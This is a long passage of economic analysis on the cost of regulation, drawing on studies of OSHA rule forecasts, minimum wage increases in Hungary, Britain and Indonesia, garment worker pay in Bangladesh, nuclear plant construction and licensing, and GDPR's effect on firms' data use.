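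The eight rules are not a representative sample, because the Office of Technology Assessment deliberately included controversial and expensive ones. It argued that this strengthened its finding that firms could usually comply. That is reasonable for judging whether firms can afford OSHA's rules, but the sample is less helpful for judging how accurate forecasts usually are, since vinyl chloride and cotton dust may have become famous partly because the forecasts were so wrong.

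### Why forecasts ran high

OSHA's cost estimates ran high mainly because the agency had to convince judges that an industry could comply, not predict what firms would do. The safest way was to estimate the cost of equipment that already worked, usually ventilation and enclosures. If firms could afford that equipment, the rule was feasible, whether or not they later found a cheaper method. Jaffe and colleagues had suspected that environmental forecasts ran high for a similar reason.

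OSHA's health rules mostly limit workers' exposure and leave firms some choice about how to reduce it. In the formaldehyde case, OSHA assumed that foundries would install more ventilation and enclose their equipment, but most of them switched to resins that gave off less formaldehyde. OSHA knew about these resins but did not base its estimate on them.

Another reason is that much of the information came from companies that opposed the rules. For vinyl chloride, OSHA published no cost estimate of its own. The least accurate figures came from its consultant and the affected industries, who submitted them after the public hearings, when outsiders had little chance to challenge them. OSHA later introduced earlier public review and did more of the analysis itself.

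OSHA also underestimated some costs. Ventilation cost far more than it predicted in the foundries that did install it. Hospitals spent more than predicted on controlling ethylene oxide, a gas they use to sterilize instruments, partly because many reduced exposure well below the legal limit out of concern for workers' health and fear of lawsuits. So dividing OSHA's forecasts by two or three won't reliably give the true cost.

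### What later studies can miss

Low spending can also mean that firms did not comply. Smelters that recycle lead from old batteries were supposed to install new equipment to bring the lead in their air below 50 micrograms per cubic meter. By early 1994, most had not even met the previous limit of 200. They relied instead on respirators, protective clothing and better hygiene, which cost less, and OSHA largely tolerated this. Workers' blood lead levels still fell considerably, partly because environmental rules had reduced lead elsewhere. But the $20 million in the table is less than it would have cost to meet the limit with new equipment, as the rule required.

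Many small smelters also closed. Lead prices had fallen sharply and the smelters also faced new environmental rules, so OSHA was at most one cause. A survey of the remaining smelters' spending would omit those that closed, just as the PACE survey omits closed factories. The Office of Technology Assessment thought that far more smelters would have closed if the industry had spent as much as OSHA forecast.

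Spending figures also omit the value of products and machines that firms never get to use. The power press rule was meant to relax an earlier restriction by letting factories use a sensor to start a metal-stamping machine once the worker's hands were clear. OSHA expected this to save manufacturers about $182 million a year through higher productivity, at a cost of $49 million to $77 million. But the rule required an independent organization to certify each system, and none would do so because they feared lawsuits. Hardly any factories adopted the sensors, so firms spent almost nothing on them. If OSHA's estimates were right, the certification requirement cost firms a net gain of $105 million to $133 million a year, though some factories got similar benefits from other devices.

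These examples show that later studies can understate costs, but they don't invalidate the cotton and vinyl chloride results. Those industries did meet the new limits, and the Office of Technology Assessment found little sign that the rules had caused many closures. It also found that the formaldehyde rule had closed no more than a few foundries, even though the industry was shrinking quickly for other reasons.

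### Random inspections

All these studies depend on a guess about what firms would have done without a rule. David Levine, Michael Toffel and Matthew Johnson avoided much of this problem in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012). California's safety agency had randomly chosen some workplaces in dangerous industries for inspection. The researchers compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen.

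Injury rates fell 9.4% and the cost of injuries fell 26% at the inspected workplaces relative to the others. The researchers found no detectable effect on employment, sales, credit ratings or whether the firm survived. If making workplaces safer had seriously damaged these firms, the researchers should have seen some sign of it.

However, the experiment measured the effect of inspections, not the rules. Workplaces in the comparison group had to follow the same rules, and many had presumably already paid to do so. The sample of 818 workplaces is also too small to reliably detect a change in sales of about 1%, which is roughly the cost that OSHA's screen allows.

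## Minimum wages and factory pay

OSHA looks more closely at an industry when a rule would cost it 1% of its revenue. A minimum wage increase can cost a low-wage employer several times that share. Most pollution and safety rules make firms buy and run particular equipment, whereas a pay rule raises the price of labor, which firms already buy in large quantities. Even in the ten American industries with the highest pollution control costs, firms spent about five times as much on labor as on pollution control.

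### Payroll arithmetic

Before the firm makes any changes, a pay rule costs it

share of revenue = s × g

Here s is the affected workers' pay divided by the firm's revenue, and g is their average raise. If affected wages are 10% of revenue and rise by 20%, the firm's costs rise by 2% of revenue. For the hypothetical firm with a profit of 8 on revenue of 100, that is a quarter of its profit.

Both terms are easy to overstate. Many employees already earn more than the new minimum, so s is usually smaller than the whole payroll. Others earn between the old and new minimums, so g is usually smaller than the rise in the minimum. In 2013, American campaigners wanted to raise the federal minimum wage from $7.25 an hour to as much as $10.50, a 45% increase. *The Costs to Fast-Food Restaurants of a Minimum Wage Increase* estimates that this increase would have cost the average fast-food restaurant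 2.7% of its sales. A critic at the *Columbia Journalism Review* thought the figure was too low.

Higher wages add to the cost of each unit the firm makes, so the firm has a direct reason to raise its prices. It can also reduce the cost by employing fewer people or replacing them with machines.

### Hungary doubles its minimum wage

In April 2000, the Hungarian government unexpectedly announced that it would raise the monthly minimum wage from 25,500 forints to 40,000 in 2001 and 50,000 in 2002. The two increases raised it from about 35% of the median wage to 55%. Unions had asked for a 13% increase, and both unions and employers opposed the plan because they feared job losses.

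Harasztosi and Lindner's *Who Pays for the Minimum Wage?* (2019) followed about 19,500 firms through the change. At the average firm, 43% of workers had earned less than the new minimum. The table gives their estimates of how much more each outcome changed at a firm where all workers had earned less than the new minimum than at one where none had.

| Change since 2000 | By 2002 | By 2004 |
|---|---|---|
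| Labor cost per worker | +49% | +43% |
| Employment | −7.6% | −10.0% |
| Total labor cost | +32.5% | +23.8% |
| Revenue | +6.6% | +3.6% |
| Prices (manufacturers only) | +4.3% | +10.8% |
| Machinery, buildings and other capital | +14.8% | +27.0% |
| Profit, as a share of revenue in 2000 | −1.1 points | −0.8 points |

About one in ten low-wage jobs disappeared, counting those at firms that closed. As with the comparisons of American counties, this figure overstates the national loss if less affected firms hired some of the workers or took over some of the business.

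By 2002, total labor cost at a fully affected firm had risen by an amount equal to 3.8% of its earlier revenue. The average firm's profit had been only 3.2% of revenue, so most fully affected firms could not have paid the whole increase out of profit. They raised their prices, and revenue rose by 6.6%. Of that, 3.8 points went on materials and minor items, and the other 2.8 points went toward the higher wage bill. Buyers, some of them other businesses, therefore paid 74% of the increase in labor cost, and owners paid the remaining 1.0 point, or 26%. The split was similar in 2004.

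That split depends on which firms are compared. When Harasztosi and Lindner allowed for differences between industries, buyers paid nearly all of the increase.

### Exporters and local firms

Harasztosi and Lindner defined exporters as firms that earned at least 40% of their revenue abroad. These firms did much worse than average. When their labor cost per worker rose by 10%, their employment fell by 8.4% and their revenue by 6.5%. In businesses that serve local customers, such as shops and restaurants, the same increase reduced employment by only about 1%, which was not clearly different from zero, and revenue rose slightly.

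This happened even though exporters seemed better able to absorb the increase. Before the reform, their profits were 4.7% of revenue, compared with 2.1% in the local trades, and a smaller share of their workers earned less than the new minimum. But a restaurant's competitors all had to pay the higher wage, while an exporter's foreign competitors did not.

Harasztosi and Lindner estimate that exporters lost about 3.6% of their sales volume for each 1% they added to their prices, while local firms had no clear loss. If a firm's labor costs equal 20% of its revenue and rise 10%, it has to raise its prices by 2% to cover the increase. A restaurant would then sell as many meals as before and take in 2% more money, while an exporter would sell about 7% less and its revenue would fall by about 5%.

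A cost of 2% of revenue led to a loss of business several times as large for exporters, much as pollution control costs did in the most mobile American industries. The Hungarian figures don't show where the lost production went, or whether any exporter moved its own factory abroad.

### Profits in Britain

Britain introduced a national minimum wage in 1999. In *Minimum wages and firm profitability*, Draca, Machin and Van Reenen (2011) used firms' earlier wages to identify the firms it would affect most. They found that the minimum wage significantly reduced those firms' profitability. Their results fit a simple model in which every extra pound of wages comes out of profit.

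That model is less extreme than it sounds. A profit-maximizing firm hires people until the last worker brings in about as much as he or she costs, so dismissing that worker after a small raise saves very little. If the firm can't raise its prices either, its profit falls by almost the full increase in the wage bill. In Hungary, where firms could raise their prices, owners lost much less.

British profits fell more in industries where firms had more market power. This fits the pass-through formulas given earlier, in which a monopolist passes on only half of a cost increase, while competing firms that all face it pass on much more. Firms in very competitive markets also have less profit to lose. Draca and colleagues found some signs that, over time, fewer new firms entered the affected industries relative to the number that left, which would also tend to raise prices.

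### The price of a T-shirt

Clothing factories in poor countries sell to foreign brands and retailers, so they are more like Hungarian exporters than Hungarian restaurants. Campaigners for higher pay often point out that it would add little to retail prices. Pollin, Burns and Heintz (2004), in *Global Apparel Production and Sweatshop Labor*, measured labor's share of the cost of making clothes in the United States and Mexico. They concluded that small increases in retail prices could pay for substantial raises, and that these price increases were well within what American consumers had told pollsters they would accept. Consumers may be willing to pay less in practice than they say in polls.

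More recent figures for Bangladesh show that a raise can be very large relative to a factory's profit even when it is small relative to the retail price. Clean Clothes Campaign's *Fashion’s secret pricing* puts the average price of a Bangladeshi T-shirt on arrival in the EU at €1.83 in 2025. Wages make up 12% of the export price, according to Supply Chain Dive, so they come to about 22 cents per shirt. The cheapest basic T-shirts at big Swiss fashion retailers cost between €10 and €19, according to Public Eye's *13 dollars for a kilo of T-shirts*. The table assumes that the factory makes an 8% profit, like the hypothetical firm.

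| Extra wages per T-shirt, divided by | Pay doubles (€0.22) | Pay quadruples (€0.66) |
|---|---|---|
| Shop price of €19 | 1.2% | 3.5% |
| Shop price of €10 | 2.2% | 6.6% |
| Factory's price of €1.83 | 12% | 36% |
| Factory's profit of €0.15 | 150% | 450% |

Supply Chain Dive reports that Bangladesh's minimum wage is about $105 a month and that a family's cost of living in Dhaka is almost four times as high. Quadrupling pay is therefore a rough upper estimate of the cost of a living wage, since families with two earners would need a smaller raise.

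The shop price rises this little only if everyone between the factory and the customer passes on the raise and nothing more. But agents and retailers often set their prices as a percentage markup on what they pay. If they all kept the same markups, a 12% rise in the factory's price would raise the shop price by 12% too, adding €1.20 to a €10 T-shirt instead of 22 cents.

An earlier estimate for India allowed for part of this effect. The Conversation's *It would cost you 20 cents more per T-shirt* calculated that 15 Australian cents per shirt would raise Indian cotton workers' pay to a living wage. Another 5 cents would do the same for textile workers and cover the increase in agents' percentage fees. The total is less than 4% of the shirt's A$5.30 production cost. It is much lower than the Bangladeshi figure for quadrupled pay, probably in large part because it assumes a smaller gap between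 actual wages and a living wage.

### Indonesian factories under pressure

In the 1990s, Indonesian factories had to pay their workers much more. The American government threatened to withdraw tariff privileges that covered nearly a quarter of Indonesia's exports to the United States, and Indonesia responded by raising its minimum wage until it had doubled in real terms. Meanwhile, activists campaigned against poor pay and conditions in textile, clothing and shoe factories, including Nike's suppliers.

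The minimum wage applied to all manufacturers, but the activists concentrated on a few industries. In *Moving Up or Moving Out?*, Harrison and Scorse (2004) used this difference to separate the effects of the minimum wage from those of the activism. They attribute a 25% increase in unskilled workers' real wages between 1990 and 1996 to the higher minimum wage. This was much less than the rise in the minimum because many factories had already paid more than the old minimum and others ignored the new one. The higher minimum reduced unskilled employment by as much as 10 percentage points.

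In the industries that activists targeted, real wages at foreign-owned and exporting plants rose by a further 10% to 20% relative to similar plants in other industries. Together, the law and the campaigns raised unskilled workers' real wages at targeted plants by as much as 50%. These plants became more likely to close, but the surviving ones added enough jobs to offset those lost. The published version of the study, *Multinationals and Anti-Sweatshop Activism* (2010), reports that targeted firms also invested less and made lower profits, and that smaller plants were the ones more likely to close. It found that the campaigns had no significant effect on employment.

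In *Improving the conditions of workers?* (2005), Harrison and Scorse note that demand for clothing and shoes was growing at the time, so foreign-owned and exporting firms added jobs despite higher wages. Firms in a shrinking industry might have responded differently.

Makioka (2021), in *The impact of anti‐sweatshop activism on employment*, disputes the finding on jobs. He found that the campaigns reduced employment at multinationals in Indonesia, and suggests that earlier researchers missed this because the targeted firms differed in other ways from the comparison firms.

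### When the buyer can switch suppliers

A retailer that could easily afford to pay 22 cents more for a T-shirt has little reason to if another factory will make it at the old price. According to Clean Clothes Campaign, brands start negotiations with a fixed target price, knowing that if one factory refuses, another will accept.

On an order of a million shirts, switching to the cheaper factory saves the brand €220,000. A brand that buys from independent factories can switch without building or closing a plant. It mainly has to find and check a new supplier, so it can be worth switching for a cost difference far too small to justify relocating a factory. The factory that loses the order still has its building, machines and debts, so many owners accept a low price instead.

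A national minimum wage protects factories from being undercut by others in the same country, but not by factories abroad. texfash's *Hidden Price of UK-Made Fashion* reports on a survey of 48 British clothing makers, three-quarters of which absorbed minimum wage increases with no change in the prices they received. The sample is small, and manufacturers have an interest in complaining about their customers. But the result is similar to what happened to Hungarian exporters, who also faced competitors that did not have to pay the higher wage.

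The activists in Indonesia partly avoided this problem by pressuring brands. Nike could not escape bad publicity by moving its orders to another country with equally bad conditions. Still, profits fell at targeted plants, which suggests that the brands did not fully reimburse them for higher wages.

After the Rana Plaza factory disaster in Bangladesh in 2013, brands enforced two agreements on fire and building safety at their suppliers there. *Anti-sweatshop activism and the safety-employment tradeoff* estimates that the reaction to the disaster left Bangladesh with 33% fewer clothing factories by 2016 and 28% fewer clothing workers by 2017 than it would otherwise have had. The paper uses a weighted mix of other countries to represent Bangladesh without the disaster, so its estimates could include the effects of anything else that changed in Bangladesh at the time. European buyers did not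 abandon the country, which now supplies 61% of the cotton T-shirts the EU imports, according to Clean Clothes Campaign.

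## Nuclear power, where safety rules take a large share of cost

Most industries discussed so far spent a few percent of their sales or less on complying with a rule, although some, such as makers of organic chemicals, seem to have lost much more. Nuclear power is a clearer exception. According to the Institute for Progress's *Why Does Nuclear Power Plant Construction Cost So Much?* (2023), American plants begun in the late 1960s cost $1,000 or less per kilowatt of capacity, in 2010 dollars, and plants begun ten years later cost nine times as much. Regulators added many safety requirements over the same period, and people still disagree about how much of the increase those requirements caused.

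Construction costs matter more for nuclear plants than for most other power plants because nuclear fuel is cheap. Building and financing the plant makes up 60% to 80% of the cost of nuclear electricity. For electricity from gas, fuel makes up as much as 70% of the cost.

### How safety rules add to the cost

Some rules require more materials and labor. In the 1970s, American regulators asked for stronger structures, barriers against fire and flooding, and more monitoring equipment. The number of official guides to acceptable design and construction rose from 21 in 1971 to 143 in 1978. The industry's trade association estimated that the changes of the 1970s roughly doubled the materials, equipment and labor needed per unit of capacity, and tripled the engineering work. The association had an interest in blaming regulators. An Oak Ridge estimate cited by the Institute for Progress found that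 the volume of materials generally rose by only 25% to 50%. Some of the new rules filled serious gaps. Designers had not considered earthquakes until a company proposed a plant near California's San Andreas fault.

Many rules also applied to plants already under construction. Moving a pipe after the concrete has been poured can mean cutting a hole, rerouting other pipes and stopping work nearby, which costs more than changing a drawing. A 1980 study found that workers at nuclear sites lost 11 hours a week to missing materials and tools, 8 hours to overcrowding and coordination with other crews, and almost 6 hours to redoing work. Poor management also causes such losses, so it is hard to say how many of these hours the rules caused.

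Quality control also adds to the cost. Nuclear plants use the same reinforcing steel as ordinary buildings, but builders have to test and document it much more thoroughly. By one estimate, quality control makes up 23% of the cost of concrete and 41% of the cost of structural steel in nuclear plants. Some nuclear-grade components cost 50 times as much as ordinary industrial ones. Many manufacturers don't try to qualify as nuclear suppliers, so those that qualify have little competition.

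### What a year's delay costs

All of this slows construction, and the owner pays interest on the money it has already spent. Suppose a company borrows $1 billion at the start of each year for six years, at 8% interest. When it finishes the plant, it owes, in billions of dollars,

1.08 + 1.08² + 1.08³ + 1.08⁴ + 1.08⁵ + 1.08⁶ = 7.92

If the regulator then took another year to let the plant open, the debt would grow by 8%, or $634 million. Keeping 1,000 people on site at $150,000 each would cost another $150 million, so the delay would add almost $0.8 billion, or 10% of what the plant had cost. Five years of delay at this stage would add $3.7 billion in interest alone.

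The cost of a delay depends on when it happens. A one-year delay halfway through construction, after three of the six payments, would add $353 million in interest by the time the plant opened, while a delay before the company had borrowed anything would add almost none. A delay costs the most when the product is finished but the company can't sell it, which could also be true for an AI developer with a trained model.

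*Sources of cost overrun in nuclear power plant construction* (Eash-Gates, Klemun and colleagues, 2020) reports that interest made up about 35% of the total cost of American plants begun in the mid-1960s and about 65% for those begun in the mid-1970s. Delays caused only part of this increase, because inflation had also pushed up interest rates.

### How much of the increase was due to safety rules

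Eash-Gates and colleagues first compared the cost of building a plant with a standard Westinghouse reactor in 1976 and 1987, using 61 cost components and leaving out interest. The reactor design had not changed, but the plant had become much more expensive. Indirect costs, such as engineering, supervision and temporary buildings, accounted for 72% of the increase. We can't tell from this how much of the increase was due to the rules, because engineers and supervisors spend time both on new requirements and on sorting out badly organized work.

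To separate the causes, the researchers modeled the direct cost of the containment building, the airtight steel and concrete structure around the reactor. The building's direct cost more than doubled between 1976 and 2017.

| Cause | Share of the increase |
|---|---|
| Safety inspections and procedures that slowed construction | About 30% |
| Worsening performance on site, from causes such as low morale and missing tools | About 40% |
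| Research and development, including a new design | About 30% |

The split depends on the researchers' judgment about what caused each change, and the full share due to safety may be higher than 30%. The new design, for example, was partly meant to improve safety. It cools the reactor in an emergency with less action by operators, but requires a much thicker steel shell. Safety rules may also have contributed indirectly to low morale.

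The amount of material workers installed per hour fell five to six times as fast at nuclear sites as in American construction generally, so the wider decline in construction productivity explains little of the problem. At two recent projects, in Georgia and South Carolina, workers placed concrete eight to thirteen times more slowly than estimated in the industry's cost guidelines.

The Institute for Progress applies the 30% figure to whole plants, but Eash-Gates and colleagues calculated it for a single building whose direct cost was only 3% to 4% of a plant's total. The Institute also cites a 1980 study with a much higher estimate, that new regulation raised the cost of a plant by 176% between the late 1960s and the mid-1970s. That is nearly as large as the total increase of 190% that the Cato Institute's *Would Carbon Tax Rejuvenate Nuclear Energy?* reports across the 48 reactors begun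 from 1967 onward and finished before 1979. The 1980 study therefore seems to attribute little of the increase to other causes, such as poor management.

Assuming that the plant accounts for 70% of the cost of electricity, both estimates convert to a rough share of that cost. If rules raised a plant's cost by 176%, they make up 1.76/2.76, or 64%, of the new cost, and about 45% of the cost of its electricity. For the lower estimate, suppose the whole plant's cost doubled and rules caused 30% of the increase, as they did for the containment building. Rules would then make up 15% of the plant's cost and about 10% of the cost of its electricity. This lower figure is still ten times OSHA's threshold of 1% of revenue, and it leaves out rules already in force in 1976.

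### Why costs rose less in France and South Korea

*Can China break the 'cost curse' of nuclear power?* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) finds that construction costs rose about tenfold in the United States between the 1960s and the 2000s, but may have only doubled in France. In China they had halved by the early 2000s and have stayed roughly level since. South Korean costs fell from $3,527 per kilowatt for a reactor begun in 1972 to $1,690 for a pair begun in 1997, according to Roger Pielke's AEI essay *Can America Build Nuclear Again?*

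Some of these figures are doubtful. Koomey, Hultman and Grubler, in *A Reply to "Historical Construction Costs of Global Nuclear Power Reactors"*, point out that the South Korean numbers come from the country's nuclear utility and that nobody has independently audited them. They also argue that the usual French total of €73 billion leaves out interest and €10 billion of construction costs. Adding the €10 billion would raise French costs by 14%, far too little to close the gap with the United States.

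The Breakthrough Institute's *It's the Regulation, Stupid* argues that regulation explains much of the American cost increase, because costs jumped twice, each time after regulators rewrote the rules. The first jump followed a 1971 court decision that required thorough environmental reviews of reactors. Plants finished under the new rules cost about 25% more than earlier ones. The second followed the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. Reactors under construction at the time of the accident had a median cost 2.8 times that of reactors finished before it.

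The timing fits, but the sizes of the increases are harder to explain. An increase of 25% is small compared with the 190% rise in costs before the Three Mile Island accident. According to the Institute for Progress, the safety changes required after the accident added only an estimated 10% to the labor cost of a new plant and 15% to the cost of its materials. Most of the later jump must therefore have come from something else, such as delays, mismanagement or rebuilding half-finished plants.

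Others give more weight to standardization. France built long series of nearly identical reactors, and the head of its state utility said that engineers' ideas for improvements had to wait for the next series. In the United States, however, Eash-Gates and colleagues found that costs rose within all four of the standard reactor designs they examined. The rest of the plant often differed from site to site, and the rules kept changing. The two explanations overlap, since a company can repeat a design only as long as regulators accept it. France and South Korea also each had a single dominant utility, so comparing countries can't easily separate the effect of stable rules from that of central control.

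Differences in safety rules explain only some of the cost differences between similar reactors. *Effects of Regulatory Differences on Nuclear Power Plant Construction Costs and Schedules* (Heikkilä, 2025) used a cost model to compare two Korean designs. The one adapted to European rules cost clearly more per unit of power, and much of the difference came from a second containment structure and a device to catch melted fuel. The paper also compared Hinkley Point C in Britain with Taishan in China, which has the same type of reactor. The British plant was far more expensive, but mostly because labor and materials cost more.

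### Utilities build other plants instead

An American utility can avoid the cost of nuclear safety rules by building a coal or gas plant instead of a reactor. Its customers get the same electricity, and switching costs almost nothing if it hasn't started building yet. A clothing company can avoid rules by moving its factory abroad and shipping the clothes back, but a utility can't do this with a reactor because it has to generate most of its power fairly near the people who use it.

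American utilities switched away from nuclear power. They stopped ordering reactors after 1978 and cancelled many they had already ordered. A utility in Washington State cancelled several plants after their estimated cost rose from $4.1 billion to more than $24 billion, and then defaulted on $2 billion of bonds. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote in 1984 that nuclear power had become an option "that no electric utility would seriously consider".

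Besides safety rules, weak growth in demand contributed to the cancellation of American nuclear plants, according to Koomey and colleagues, who note that 40% of the cancellations came before Three Mile Island. Uncertain demand made slow projects especially risky. *Nuclear Power in an Age of Uncertainty*, the Office of Technology Assessment's 1984 report, estimated that a utility needing power by 2000 would have to order a typical nuclear plant by 1988 or 1990, but could wait until 1996 or 1997 to order gas turbines. Coal plants had become more expensive too, according to NRRI (1980), a research institute for utility regulators, so the cost of nuclear power rose less relative to coal than in absolute terms.

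Pielke notes that American gas generation has more than tripled since 2000, while nuclear generation has stayed flat. Cheap gas from fracking contributed to this, as did the problems with the last two large nuclear projects. The one in Georgia cost more than twice its original budget, and the owners of the one in South Carolina abandoned it in 2017 after spending $9 billion.

The safety rules applied to every American reactor, so they didn't favor one owner over another, but they did put nuclear power at a disadvantage against coal and gas. Whether a firm can pass on a compliance cost therefore depends on whether its direct competitors and the makers of substitutes also pay it.

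### Licensing changes since 2025

In May 2025, President Trump ordered an overhaul of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors. That August, NRC staff gave developers more freedom to start construction before the agency decides on a license. A new licensing framework that took effect in April 2026 lets factories load fuel into reactors before delivery and supports standardized designs, according to Construction Owners' *U.S. Finalizes First New Nuclear Reactor Licensing Framework Since 1956*. In July the agency proposed a further 553-page overhaul, which *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026) describes as possibly its most consequential in a generation.

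In October the NRC set a target of about a year for most contested hearings, which had often taken several years, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Finalizes Contested Hearing Rule, Targets Six-Month Resolution for Simplest Cases* (2026). The hearings will now run alongside the technical review instead of after it. Another NRC rule lets companies rely on safety approvals that the Energy or War Department has given to demonstration reactors.

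No company has finished a plant under the new rules, so there is no evidence of their effect on construction costs. The agency forecasts net savings. But many of the changes shorten the review before construction, when a company has little money tied up, so they should save much less interest than avoiding a delay near the end of construction.

In an earlier reform in the 1990s, regulators began approving complete designs in advance, partly to avoid changes during construction. But builders at the Georgia and South Carolina projects then needed several extra approvals whenever they had to depart from the design, which made delays worse. The American Nuclear Society's *Nuclear power's new rule book* (2026) warns that the latest reforms are overwhelming the NRC and could unsettle investors.

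### Drug trials

Proving safety is also a major cost in medicine, where companies must test a new drug on people before they can sell it. *Innovation in the pharmaceutical industry* (DiMasi, Grabowski and Hansen, 2016) estimates that companies spend an average of $1.4 billion per drug brought to market, including spending on failed drugs, and that 69% of this goes on human trials. Only part of that is a compliance cost, because trials also test whether a drug works, and companies would run some of them even if no law required it. The estimate relies on confidential data from drug companies, which outsiders can't check. Including the return that investors could have earned elsewhere during development raises the total to $2.6 billion, so almost half of the cost comes from the time that development takes.

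## Compliance staff, data rules and AI laws

Software companies have little equipment to change, unlike utilities, which a regulator can order to build thicker walls. For software companies, compliance mostly takes staff time, and sometimes means giving up data they could otherwise collect or keep. The same is true of most rules that AI developers face. Firms rarely record the hours their staff spend on compliance, so economists have had to infer them.

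### Measuring compliance from job descriptions

For *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States*, Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic (2023) used O*NET, a US government database that describes what people in each occupation do. They searched its 19,636 task descriptions for words such as "regulation" and "statutes", then removed false matches by hand, such as tasks in which "codes" meant computer code. They gave each of the remaining 829 tasks a score of up to 1, with lower scores for tasks that also served other purposes.

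The average score of an occupation's tasks, weighted by importance, is their estimate of how much of its working time goes to regulation. Compliance officers had the highest figure, 34.3%. Trebbi and colleagues then combined these estimates with government survey data on jobs and pay at about 1.2 million workplaces:

RegIndex = 100 × Σ (r_j × n_j × w_j) / Σ (n_j × w_j)

Here r_j is the share of time that occupation j spends on regulation, n_j is the number of people the firm employs in that occupation, and w_j is their average pay. Suppose a firm with a $3 million wage bill employs one compliance officer at $80,000, and its other employees spend no time on regulation. Its index is 100 × 0.343 × 80,000 / 3,000,000, or 0.9%.

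Between 2002 and 2014, the average firm spent 1.34% of its wage bill on compliance. A broader definition, which includes tax compliance and is less strict about tasks with several purposes, gives 3.33%. Under the narrower definition, the typical firm spent less than 1% and a few spent more than 10%. According to NBER's *Tracking the Cost of Complying with Government Regulation* (2023), compliance's share of the wage bill was 3.9% in transit and ground transportation, 3.3% in investment funds and 2.3% in chemicals.

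These are shares of wages, so the shares of revenue are smaller. If wages make up 30% of a firm's revenue, the two averages come to 0.4% and 1.0% of revenue. If wages make up half of revenue, as they might at a software company, the averages come to 0.7% and 1.7%.

The index seems to respond to real changes in the rules. It rose at credit card companies after Congress restricted their fees in 2009. It fell in oil and gas extraction after a 2005 law exempted the industry from some environmental rules, then rose when the government tightened regulation after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010. An older measure, which counts restrictive words in federal regulations, wrongly showed regulation of oil and gas increasing after the 2005 law.

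The index leaves out spending on outside lawyers and accountants, although trade surveys suggest that this makes up less than 10% of compliance costs in finance and manufacturing. It also leaves out equipment, which would raise the total by about 20%, as well as buildings, the one-off cost of learning new rules, and investments that firms abandon because of regulation. But it counts all regulatory work, including any that a firm would have done without a rule.

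### Why mid-sized firms pay the largest share

The share of wages that goes to compliance rises with firm size up to about 500 employees and then falls. At its peak, it is 47% higher than at the smallest firms and 18% higher than at the largest.

Trebbi and colleagues found evidence for two causes of this pattern. First, many American rules exempt small firms or require less of them, so a firm has to follow more rules as it grows. Second, large firms save money by giving compliance work to specialists who serve the whole company. The researchers found no evidence that the pattern arises because agencies enforce the rules more strictly against firms of one size than another.

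Compliance takes a smaller share of revenue at large firms because of fixed costs, which don't grow with sales. A legal team that costs $300,000 a year takes 3% of revenue at a firm with sales of $10 million, but 0.03% at a firm with sales of $1 billion. Without exemptions, rules that require such a team would cost small firms the largest share of their revenue.

### A much higher estimate

Crain and Crain (2023) estimate in *The Cost of Federal Regulation to the U.S. Economy* that federal rules cost $3.079 trillion in 2022, or 12% of GDP. The National Association of Manufacturers, which lobbies for companies subject to these rules, commissioned the study. Its total is more than ten times the highest estimate by Trebbi and colleagues, $289 billion for 2014, which uses the broad definition and includes equipment. Yet Crain and Crain counted only federal rules, while the job data Trebbi and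 colleagues used also cover state and local ones.

The main reason for the gap is that two-thirds of the $3.079 trillion is an estimate of lost economic output, not of what firms spent. Crain and Crain compared 36 OECD countries between 2000 and 2022, using an index of how well each country's laws and regulations support competitive business. Each additional point on the index was associated with about 6% higher GDP per person. The United States scored 6.9 in 2022, while the leading countries, such as Finland and Denmark, scored about 8.1. Crain and Crain concluded that American GDP would be roughly $2 trillion higher if the United States had a score similar to those countries'.

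In principle, this method can detect losses that no firm's accounts would show, such as those from businesses that regulation kept people from starting. But it assumes that better rules cause higher incomes, when richer countries may find it easier to write good rules. The index also measures the quality of a country's rules, so it is a poor guide to how much firms spend to comply with them. EPI's *NAM's “Cost of Regulations” Estimate* called the same approach "completely unconvincing" when Crain and Crain used it in an earlier study. EPI is a think tank with ties to labor unions, which often favor stricter rules.

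The remaining $1 trillion comes mostly from official estimates of the cost of environmental, safety, security and tax rules. About $120 billion of it is the value of time that individuals and tax-exempt organizations spend on their taxes, which isn't a cost to firms. Excluding that leaves about $890 billion, roughly three times the $289 billion, or less after adjusting for inflation. Much of this gap probably comes from buildings and pollution control equipment that the job data don't cover. Official forecasts can also be too high, as OSHA's often were.

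The two studies also disagree about small firms. Crain and Crain estimate that regulation costs manufacturers with fewer than 50 employees $50,100 per worker, about twice the cost for those with 100 or more. Most of that comes from environmental rules. In the job data for the whole economy, the smallest firms spend the lowest share of wages on compliance.

### Europe's privacy law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which took effect in May 2018, requires firms to protect personal data, keep records of how they use it, and correct or delete it when people ask. Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues (2024), in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare EU firms with similar American firms from 2015 to 2021. Two years after the law took effect, the EU firms stored 26% less data and used 15% less computing than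 the American ones. One of the researchers works at Microsoft, which sells cloud services.

GDPR's costs don't appear on a cloud bill, so Demirer and colleagues inferred them from how firms used data and computing. They estimated how firms change their mix of the two when cloud prices change. They then calculated the increase in the cost of data that would explain the change in EU firms' mix after GDPR, assuming that these firms would otherwise have followed the American trend. The estimated increase was 22% on average, 29% for the smallest fifth of firms and 14% for the largest fifth.

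How much a 22% increase in the cost of an input raises a firm's total costs depends on the input's share of the budget, as with a minimum wage. GDPR raised the cost of data for software firms by 28%, but firms spend much more on computing than on data, so the combined cost of the two rose by only 5.3%. Data and computing together made up about 12% of software firms' costs, so their total costs rose by about 0.6% (12% of 5.3%).

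| | Software | Services | Manufacturing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in cost of data | 28.1% | 20.3% | 15.3% |
| Increase in cost of data and computing together | 5.3% | 3.3% | 2.5% |
| Data and computing as share of total cost | 11.8% | 5.0% | 3.1% |
| Increase in total production cost | 0.62% | 0.16% | 0.08% |

The last row is a rough calculation. The shares of total cost come from industry surveys of IT spending as a share of revenue, and the plausible range for software firms is 0.29% to 1.57%.

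Total costs rose so little because data was a small part of the budget. Firms saved very little by changing their mix of data and computing, which are hard to substitute for each other.

The increase in total cost would be much larger if a rule made an essential input extremely expensive. Suppose an input with no substitute makes up 5% of a firm's costs. Total costs rise by about 1% if its price rises by 22%, but by 45% if its price rises tenfold. The increase would also be larger if a rule raised the price of computing for AI developers, since computing is one of their biggest expenses.

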